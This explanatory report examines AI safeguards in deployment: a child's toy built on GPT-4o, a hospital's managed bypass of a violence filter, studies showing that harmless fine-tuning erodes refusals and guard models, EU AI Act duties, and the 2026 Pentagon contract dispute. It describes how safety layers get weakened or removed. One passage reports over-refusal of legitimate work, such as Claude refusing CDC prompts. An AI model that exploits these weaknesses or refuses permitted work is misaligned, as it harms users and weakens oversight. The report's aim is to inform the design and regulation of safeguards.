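OpenAI expected the toymaker, FoloToy, to supply protection suited to children, and its policies made product developers responsible for keeping minors safe. It now directs any deployer whose application serves minors to separate guidance for under-18s. It still only recommends its moderation tool and does not require it. FoloToy presumably expected GPT-4o's safety training to keep the conversation decent. When it later promised stronger moderation of its own, it accepted that the training was not enough.

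GPT-4o's training protected against some dangers but offered little protection here. A general-purpose model may properly answer an adult's question about sex or how to light a match, but the same answer is harmful when a teddy bear gives it to a small child. Only safety layers that took the child's age into account could prevent that harm, and FoloToy was responsible for providing them.

It is not known whether anyone had switched off a safeguard. The published conversations are consistent with the bear having lost a filter, having a weak one or never having one. OpenAI's suspension was effective, but it came after a consumer group had tested the toy, which was already on sale. A requirement to show test results before launch would have meant that OpenAI checked the toy before anyone bought it.

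### Which safeguards does a developer's interface include?

One developer's products may carry different safety layers, so a deployer who finds a company's public chatbot well behaved can't assume that the same model will behave that way through the API. OpenAI notes that its cyber safeguards on the API differ from those in Codex, its programming agent.

A local newspaper that builds a voting guide on the API, for example, would need to know which of the public chatbot's safeguards it has to replace. Developers could list the safeguards included in each product, as car makers list the safety features in each model. Without a list, the newspaper can ask the chatbot and the API the same questions on the same day and compare the answers.

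### A hospital relaxes its violence filter

Suppose a hospital gives its staff a general AI assistant through Azure OpenAI. Doctors want it to summarise the records of patients injured in assaults, but the violence filter blocks many of these records. The hospital also has to consider the requests the filter is meant to stop, since a member of staff, or someone using a stolen login, might ask for help to threaten or injure a person.

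These figures are invented for the example. Each year the assistant receives 10,000 assault records and 100 dangerous requests. At the default setting, the filter wrongly blocks 30% of the records. The model's safety training and the filter each miss 10% of the dangerous requests, with a β of 0.3. If the hospital raises the threshold to block only high-severity content, the filter wrongly blocks 5% of the records but misses 40% of the dangerous requests.

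The hospital could also build a separate tool for the summaries. Staff would enter a record number and get back a summary, but could not type other requests. Only five of the 100 dangerous requests could reach this tool, for example as instructions hidden in a patient's record. The other 95 would go to the general assistant, which would keep its default filter. A clinician would check each summary and catch 80% of the dangerous requests that get past the model.

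| Arrangement | Assault records blocked per year | Dangerous requests that get through per year |
|---|---|---|
| Default filter on the general assistant | 3,000 | 3.5 |
| High-severity content only | 500 | 5.6 |
| Violence filter off | 0 | 10 |
| Filter off only in the separate summary tool | 0 | 3.8 |
| Separate tool, with a clinician checking each summary | 0 | 3.4 |

Switching the filter off for the whole assistant nearly triples the number of dangerous requests that get through. Raising the threshold is a poor compromise because the 500 records it still blocks would tend to describe the worst injuries. The separate tool removes all the false alarms and barely changes the number of dangerous requests that get through. Most of that benefit comes from limiting where the filter is off, since the total would rise only from 3.4 to 3.8 even if busy clinicians approved every summary without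 reading it.

In the last row, the general assistant lets through 95 × 0.0349, or about 3.3 requests, where 0.0349 is the two layers' joint miss rate, calculated with the beta-factor formula. The summary tool lets through 5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1 requests.

To treat this as a managed bypass, the hospital would need to settle the following before it changes anything:

- **Approval.** The hospital's head of clinical safety signs, not the team that wants the tool finished. Microsoft must approve as well, because the filter will be fully off.
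- **Scope.** Only the violence filter changes. The self-harm, hate, sexual-content and jailbreak filters stay on.
- **Compensating measures.** The clinician checks each summary, and the hospital turns on the detector for instructions hidden in documents, which Azure leaves off by default.
- **Time limit.** The approval lasts 90 days, and renewals count as one continuous bypass.
- **Visibility and records.** The tool displays that the filter is off. The hospital logs every change of settings, along with any request that names a different filter configuration, so that the general assistant cannot quietly borrow the relaxed one.
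- **Restoration.** When the filter goes back on, staff send it violent test sentences and confirm that it blocks them. They repeat the test whenever the model changes.

A better version would leave the filter running but have it label content instead of blocking it. Microsoft offers this option, with the same approval, for models but not for agents, so the hospital would have to build the summary tool directly on the model. Doctors would get their summaries, and the labels would show how often the filter flags ordinary records. A reviewer could also look first at the few summaries the filter rates most severe.

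When the 90-day limit on the bypass expires, the hospital should have to decide what to do next. It will still be treating assault victims, so it should redesign the filter. It could use the labelled records to build and test one that distinguishes a description of a past injury from a threat or an instruction. Once the new filter works, it can replace the violence filter in the summary tool, and the bypass will no longer be needed.

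The hospital may also want an exemption from abuse monitoring, since the records contain confidential patient data. Microsoft has separate application forms for changing filters and for changing abuse monitoring, and each request could look reasonable by itself. Similarly, Uber's decision to use one operator per car may have looked reasonable to anyone who forgot that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off. If the hospital makes both changes, no violence filter will catch a dangerous request that gets past the model, and Microsoft's reviewers will have no stored prompt to examine. The hospital should therefore assess the two changes together and keep its own record of prompts for someone outside the project team to review.

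## Retraining a supplied model, and who answers for it under European law

The hospital in the last example changed a filter's settings but left the model alone. Many deployers go further and retrain the model on their own data, which is usually called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken the developer's safety training even if the data is harmless. The deployer may not notice, because the model can get better at the deployer's task at the same time.

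Under the European Union's AI Act, some companies that modify a model take on some of the developer's legal duties. The European Commission identifies these companies mainly by how much computing power the modification used, but retraining can weaken safeguards even when it uses very little.

### How harmless data weakens safety training

Retraining changes the same weights that safety training adjusted. If a deployer supplies 2,000 customer-service conversations, the training software changes the weights until the model's answers resemble the ones in the data. Nothing in this process protects the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the conversations probably contain few refusals that would reinforce it.

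In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that retraining a model on common, harmless datasets could weaken its safety training. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) recount in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that this weakening occurred both in models anyone could download and in models customers could reach only through an API.

*DataShield* (2026) offers an explanation. Its retrained models could still recognise harmful requests but had become more likely to comply with any request. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), safety training lasts longer when the developer's safety examples are unlike the customer's data. A developer with thousands of customers cannot ensure this for all of them.

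### Korean answers after 78 minutes on a laptop

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) retrained a model as a small business might. They trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless instructions, 600 each in English, Korean and Chinese. One run took about 78 minutes on a laptop. They then gave the original and retrained models the same 291 harmful requests in each language. A separate guard model, trained specially for safety checks, judged the answers.

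The table gives averages over three runs. The last two rows show attempts to prevent the damage during retraining.

| Model | Unsafe answers flagged, English | Unsafe answers flagged, Korean | Harmless English requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9% | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Retrained | 7.8% | 17.9% | 6.4% |
| Retrained with SafeGrad | 4.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Retrained with refusals mixed in | 3.2% | 7.1% | 14.4% |

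A deployer that tested only in English would have found almost nothing wrong. The Korean rate still rose to about 18% even when Korean was left out of the training data. Safety tests therefore have to cover every language the product serves, including those not in the retraining data.

The guard's count overstated the problem. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one run without knowing which model had produced them. They found a rise of 6 to 10 percentage points, whereas the guard's count showed 14. The share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the guard flagged was also 5.5 points higher for the retrained model, so the guard was probably reacting partly to a change in style.

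The model's score on ordinary tasks also fell, so the retraining may have damaged it generally. To check, the team retrained the original model to summarise news articles. Its summaries improved, but the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that the guard flagged still rose by 4.5 percentage points. Random changes to the weights of the same size had no detectable effect. The evidence from a second model, IBM's Granite, is weaker. The share of its Korean answers that the guard flagged doubled to 40%, but only two of four human readers detected a rise.

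Both repairs used 47 of the original model's refusals. SafeGrad adjusts each training step so that it conflicts less with those refusals. The other method adds five copies of them to the training data, which worked better in Korean but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Either may work less well in practice, because the refused requests came from the same collection as the test requests.

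### Loan decisions and medical advice

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) retrained four models on harmless data in up to five subjects. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell in 15 of 16 cases. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 points, while general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Programming data barely affected one model but cut another's refusal rate from 78% to 14%, so a deployer can't tell from the subject of its data how far the rate will fall.

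They also built two more realistic products. For the first, they retrained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a bank might accept. But it refused none of the prompts designed to draw out unfair lending decisions, and 96% of its answers to them gave reasons based on characteristics such as sex or religion.

The original model had also done badly on those prompts, refusing 8% of them and giving biased reasons in 67% of its answers. The best combination of repairs brought refusals back to 8% and reduced biased reasons to 83%. The developer's safety training had always provided little protection against this hazard, so a bank would need its own safeguards even if retraining did no damage.

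The second product was a medical assistant, retrained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions stayed about the same. The best repair blended the retrained weights with those of a safer version of the model, layer by layer. This took 4.3 seconds, raised the refusal rate to 72% and kept the medical score. A different repair, applied at full strength, cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and ruined the medical score. Each figure comes from a single run, and the team was testing its own repair software.

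Retraining has also had mixed effects on the safety of other medical models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that two medical models scored lower on safety than the general models they were built from (4.50 against 5.60, and 4.85 against 6.40). In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the UltraMedical family became safer while three others became less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless retraining could lower or raise measured safety, depending on the test and on who or what scored the answers.

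A deployer has to test its own model after each retraining. Even with the same data and settings, the three laptop runs gave Korean rates between 15% and 19%. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend also giving the guard harmless requests, to reveal any change in how it reads the new model, and having a native speaker check a sample of answers.

### What retraining does to the filters

Many filters are guard models, and many guards are retrained versions of open models that deployers also use for their products. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists common guards built on Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. If a deployer builds its assistant and its guard from the same base model, both may fail on the same inputs. That would raise the beta factor, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

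Retraining the guard as well is even riskier. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, retrained three guards on 2,000 harmless general instructions. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to zero, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. Granite Guardian's answers became so unclear that they neither refused nor complied, so the outcome would depend on whether the deployer's software blocks or passes text when the verdict is unreadable. A repair that protected the guard's internal distinction between harmful and harmless text kept Granite Guardian's refusal rate at 75%.

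The test used only 20 harmful prompts and identified refusals by keyword, so the percentages are rough. Still, a fall from 17 refusals to none is too large to be chance. The training data contained only general instructions, and a company that retrains its guard on examples labelled safe or unsafe may do better.

A filter that the developer runs separately has its own weights, so retraining the main model does not change it. It works as before if it checks only users' requests, but its error rates may shift if it checks answers, because the retrained model writes differently, as the Korean experiment showed.

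The medical assistant's refusal rates show how much this separation helps. Suppose the filter misses 10% of dangerous requests, independently of the model, and retraining it on the same data would raise that to 40% (both filter figures are invented).

| Protection besides the model's safety training | Through per 1,000 dangerous requests, original model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 425 |
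| Separate filter, unchanged | 13 | about 43 |
| Filter retrained along with the model | 13 | 170 |

The unchanged filter still stops nine in ten of the requests that reach it, but more than three times as many now get past both layers. A deployer that accepted the original 13 would have to repair the model or add another layer. If a deployer runs a downloaded model itself, it has no developer's filter.

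### Who has which duties under the AI Act

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from AI systems, its term for the products that companies build with them. In the table below, "deployer" has the Act's narrower meaning of the company that uses a system, not the one that builds it. Most of the safety duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones, in areas such as employment and law enforcement.

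| Who | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data | Since August 2025, or from August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same dates |
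| Provider of a high-risk system | Assess conformity with the law, build in human oversight, document the system, declare its accuracy | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs | Same dates as for the high-risk system's provider |

The first two rows follow the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) and *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describe the duties of high-risk system providers, and Article 26 of the Act sets out the duties of deployers.

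Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

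An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, the Act's main safety duties fall on the developers of the most powerful models, who may have no way of knowing how a customer's retraining has changed a model.

When another company builds a model into a product, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the other company takes on those for the system, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The developer must document the model's intended tasks, technical details, integration requirements and training data. The Commission's summary of this documentation does not mention how well safety training survives retraining, which a company about to retrain the model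 most needs to know. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt from supplying the documentation.

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites Kontosis, who argues that the Act's focus on models leaves responsibility for harm during use largely unresolved. Retraining is a good example, because the harm may come from a change that the developer did not make and the deployer did not notice.

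### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties under the rules for systems or the rules for models. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The initial provider must then tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes where relevant. The loan assistant would probably count as high-risk, since the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but a retailer's customer-service chatbot normally would not.

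Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company then has to document only its changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission uses compute as a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The law firm adds that the modifier and the original provider may then both have to comply. The compute threshold does not apply when the developer retrains its own model, because that retraining always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

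Modifiers often don't know how much compute the developer used. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines then substitute a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Korean experiment shows how far an ordinary retraining run is from that figure. A common estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The run went three times through 1,800 examples of at most 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), for a total of at most 5.5 million tokens. It therefore used no more than 6 × 3.35 billion × 5.5 million operations, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁷. The threshold is 300,000 times that amount, and the same laptop would have to run for more than 40 years to reach it.

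The threshold exempts most companies that adapt a model, as the Commission intended, but it does not measure damage to safeguards. A threshold low enough to include the laptop run would include almost everyone who retrains a model, even those whose mathematics data did little harm. For a model without systemic risk, a company that crossed it would still only have to document its changes, not test whether the model had become less safe.

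*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by type instead of by compute. Minor fine-tuning and written instructions to the model would count as insubstantial, while more extensive fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to get round safeguards would count as substantial. Type is a better indicator of intent than compute, but regulators would probably class fine-tuning on 1,800 harmless examples as minor.

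The most direct trigger would be a safety test run before and after retraining. It can reveal a problem only after the company has modified the model, but that is early enough if the company tests it before release. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that a full audit of training methods like its own took minutes to hours of computing, so such tests need not take much computing.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

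Williams and colleagues compared three policies for risky modifications in March 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines. The table's last column covers models whose weights anyone can download.

| Policy | Advantages | Costs | If anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the modifier | Regulators can act directly against a risky modification, and companies know what the law expects of them | Many small companies come under regulation, and some lack the information to find or fix a problem | The modifier can examine and repair the weights, but regulators may not know who it is |
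| Duties on the original developer | Regulators supervise a few well-funded companies, many of which already restrict or monitor modifications | Developers cannot foresee every modification, and may ban useful ones or watch customers too closely | The developer can test the model before release but can't monitor it or withdraw access afterwards |
| Voluntary guidance or clearer liability law | The number of regulated companies stays small, and liability can cover harms that nobody foresaw | Companies may ignore guidance, and courts act only after harm whose cause may be hard to prove | Victims may also struggle to trace who modified the model |

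They recommend first publishing guidance and including modification risks in any rules for developers, then imposing duties on modifiers only if modified models continue to cause harm. They found surprisingly few verified cases, though they acknowledge it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. The large number of modifiers is another reason not to regulate all of them heavily. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 published models derived from four small open ones.

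If duties on modifiers become necessary, Williams and colleagues suggest limiting them to companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards or have another reason to believe that the risk has become unacceptable. These companies would have to register and show that the modified model was still safe enough. This would work against deliberate tampering, but a deployer that never tests its retrained model could escape the duties because it would not know that the safeguards had weakened.

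Aviation rules offer a better starting point. A company that wants to fit a new part to a certified aircraft has to show how the change affects the whole aircraft, and regulators treat minor changes more lightly than major ones. With AI, it is hard to tell which changes are minor, since retraining on the same programming data barely affected one model but nearly eliminated another's refusals. A retrained model would therefore need a short safety test first, and heavier duties would apply only to companies that still want to release a model that fails.

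The deployer should run this test, because it has the retrained model and knows which languages and customers the product will serve. The developer should supply the test and the original model's results for comparison. If the developer hosts the retrained model, it should also keep its own filter running.

The developer of a downloadable model has to do its part before release. It could retrain the model on several kinds of ordinary business data, publish how much each run reduced the model's safety, and include a few dozen of the model's own refusals for deployers to mix into their data. Nobody could force a deployer to use the refusals, but a deployer that didn't want to weaken the safeguards would have an easy way to avoid it.

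## The Pentagon contracts of 2026: who controls the safeguards on military AI

A large customer can avoid a model's safeguards without retraining it by asking the developer to drop them from the contract. In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and two federal courts have ruled in opposite ways on whether it could.

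OpenAI and Google signed agreements that allow all lawful uses. The three companies' arrangements also differ in whether the developer could notice or stop a use it had forbidden.

### The safeguards in each arrangement

Claude Gov is a set of Claude models for national security customers, which the Department has used since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described its safeguards in an order of 27 August 2026:

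- **Safety training.** Anthropic trains each model to follow human values and intentions more reliably.
- **A monitor.** Unlike the real-time safeguards on commercial Claude, Claude Gov's monitor only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.
- **Usage terms.** These were looser than the commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban and no direct view of how the Department used the model.

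The monitor counts as a protection layer only if somebody in the Department reads the scores and acts on them.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War for the use of its models on classified systems. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that runs only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs and updates the filters and keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearance stay involved, and it can end the contract if the Department breaks the terms.

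This is the company's own account. The contract passages it published cover permitted uses and do not mention control of the filters, so outsiders cannot check how firmly the contract protects that control.

Less is known about Google's agreement, and the available details come from the press. A source confirmed to Axios that the agreement allows "all lawful use", including in classified settings. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

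| Layer | Claude Gov | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Anthropic's | OpenAI's; no version without it | Unclear |
| Filters that can block | None | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them when the government asks |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI's filters and cleared staff | Unclear |
| Place of use | Partners' platforms, beyond Anthropic's reach | Cloud only | Classified systems |
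| Usage terms | Two uses banned outright | All lawful purposes, with limits tied mostly to existing law and policy | All lawful use |

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. The district court recounts that Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a danger.

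Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designations are dated 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the risk assessment, emailed him a new draft and said they were "very close".

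### Two statutes and two rulings

According to the law firm Jones Walker, Hegseth used both a narrow defence statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers purchasing by the whole federal government. Challenges under the second law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Defence statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
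|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

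Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

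The appeals court's majority held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

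The second ruling may not be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. In San Francisco, the government had appealed against Lin's temporary March order, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

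For now, the designation under the broader law stands, and the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

### The Department's case

A safeguard can endanger people by stopping lawful work. The majority in Washington wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The commercial version of Claude had already refused legitimate prompts from the CDC. In combat, a refusal could get people killed, and the user may have no time to look for another tool.

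Even a very accurate filter could cause trouble during a long operation. Suppose it wrongly blocks one lawful request in 1,000, and an operation depends on 500 requests. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Most blocks would probably do little harm, but commanders could not know in advance which ones would be serious.

The Department also worried about deliberate interference. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Michael wrote that this raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI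 Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more broadly that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk for operations even if it never plans to sabotage them.

The Department's other argument is about authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can directly overrule a company's terms of service. If each supplier added its own moral limits, the armed forces would have to follow different rules for each product. Amodei accepted part of this argument, saying publicly that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

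Anthropic offered some flexibility, but in a form that could make the problem worse. Michael said its leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operational decisions. But a phone call is a poor way to settle which rule takes priority in combat, because it can be delayed or missed. At Überlingen, a radio report took 23 seconds to reach a busy frequency, and the controller never heard it.

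### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei told the Department that the limits came from knowing how these models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing military expertise. Manufacturers routinely set such limits. Volvo's emergency brake, for example, had a stated top speed for detecting pedestrians, and that limit did not give Volvo a veto over the driver.

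Anthropic gave a different argument for the ban on mass surveillance. It believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still do serious harm. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Testing could settle much of the dispute about weapons. The two sides could agree in advance on what a model had to achieve, and if a later model performed reliably in realistic trials, Anthropic's argument about Claude's abilities would no longer apply. The surveillance dispute is harder to settle because a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier. Congress and the courts should decide whether the government may conduct it, and Anthropic held that it should not supply the tool until they had caught up.

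Anthropic could also point to its record. In the two years its restrictions had been in place, the government had given it a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The district court noted that the government had given no concrete reason to believe Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with an operation. The court also noted that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers.

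### A limit on paper and a limit in the software

Anthropic's two bans were contractual. If the Department had used Claude Gov to track Americans, no filter would have stopped it and Anthropic would not have received an alert. The company might have learned of it months later from a journalist or a contractor, and could then have sued or refused to supply the next model. Either step might have prevented a repetition but not the first harm, as with the misuse monitoring that flags an account the next morning.

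Contractual limits still have some value. Most officials follow contracts, Department lawyers can cite the limits when a colleague proposes a forbidden use, and the limits also bind the companies whose platforms carry the model. In the hierarchy of controls, they are rules, which work as long as people obey them. They are weakest in the case that worried Anthropic most, in which the Department's leaders want a forbidden use.

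Anthropic could not reach a deployed model, change it, shut it down or read the prompts. These facts cleared it of planning sabotage, but they also meant it could do little to enforce its terms. In a sworn statement of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its true concern.

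New model versions are a more serious concern. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new model through training and that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". A military that refused every update would soon have an outdated model. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one judge called the technology "a fundamental black box" and another worried that it would remain unpredictable.

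But this is true of every supplier. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more power to interrupt an operation, because OpenAI can change its live filters without supplying a new model. If the Department's main fear was a safeguard that changes during an operation, Claude Gov was the safer product. The difference was in the contract, where OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and Anthropic did not.

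The appeals court's reasoning therefore creates a problem for independent safeguards in general. A layer protects against misuse by the deployer only if the deployer cannot switch it off, but a layer that only the supplier controls could also be used to stop the product from working. Under the majority's reading, a designation does not require evidence that the supplier intends harm. So a developer that builds an enforceable safeguard for a government customer could be in a weaker legal position than one that hands over control.

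### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about each other's safeguards

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Hegseth cutting ties with Anthropic. In a post the next day, it wrote that other AI companies had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It claimed that its own agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, "including Anthropic's", and said it had told the government Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

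Amodei was harsher in an internal memo that The Information later published. He called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Department were saying about it as lies, according to the district court's summary.

Neither company seems to have answered the other's criticism directly. OpenAI published its post before the memo became public, and in it replied to Anthropic's public argument that the contracts the Department offered would not protect Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI said that its own contract explicitly excluded mass domestic surveillance, and that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deal rules out.

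The court's description of Claude Gov largely supports OpenAI's criticism. The model had no filter that could block a request, and the two bans existed only in the written terms. OpenAI's description leaves out Claude's safety training, but that may have done little to enforce these bans. A request to match phone locations with names looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers, which the terms allowed, or to Americans, which they did not.

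The same ambiguity partly supports Amodei. A text-only filter often cannot determine whose data it is processing, or whether an officer will review a target before anyone fires. OpenAI published no miss rate for its filters on either use. Cleared staff who understand the project could supply the missing context, but only for work they are allowed to see. "Theater" still seems too strong for a filter the supplier controls, because even a mediocre one catches some careless or unauthorised users.

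OpenAI's contract also needed clearer wording. The original version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could be read as allowing monitoring with a few constraints. On 2 March OpenAI published additional language that bars intentional domestic surveillance, including the use of personal data bought from companies for that purpose. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

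The new text is much clearer, but it covers only "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking. Anthropic had warned that a model might collect more than its user intended, which would not obviously break the rule.

The clause on weapons has a similar gap. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, but the Department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording best supports this claim for the main directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date.

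Running the model only in the cloud is a technical barrier, because a drone that loses its connection also loses the model, but the barrier is less complete than OpenAI suggests. A model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected drone, and then only the filters, the contract and the people involved could prevent this.

### Which layers the Department could remove by itself

| Layer | Could the Department remove or ignore it alone? | Could the Department check it? |
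|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov's safety training | No, though it could stop using Claude | It could test the model's behaviour, but not see the causes |
| Claude Gov's risk scores | It could ignore them without Anthropic knowing | Yes, if it had access to the scores |
| Claude Gov's usage terms | Yes in practice, though it would break the contract | Yes, because it knew how it used the model |
| OpenAI's filters | No, by OpenAI's account | Only by sending test requests, and OpenAI can change the filters afterwards |
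| OpenAI's cloud-only rule | No, because OpenAI would have to supply the model for other hardware | Yes |
| OpenAI's cleared staff | Probably, because the government grants security clearances | Yes |
| Google's filters | Reportedly yes, by asking Google to adjust them | It would know what it had asked for |

How many of these layers offer protection depends on what causes the incident. If a single analyst breaks the Department's rules to look up a former partner, the Department's supervisors want to stop it as much as the developer does. Claude Gov's risk scores could help them, and so could any filters that the Department is able to relax but has not.

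If the Department's leaders decide on the forbidden use, none of the layers they control will stop it. Claude Gov would then have only its safety training, which may not detect the use. OpenAI would have its safety training, its filters, the cloud-only rule and, for as long as the Department lets them in, its staff. If the reports are right, Google's filters would not count as a safeguard, because the same leaders could ask Google to change them.

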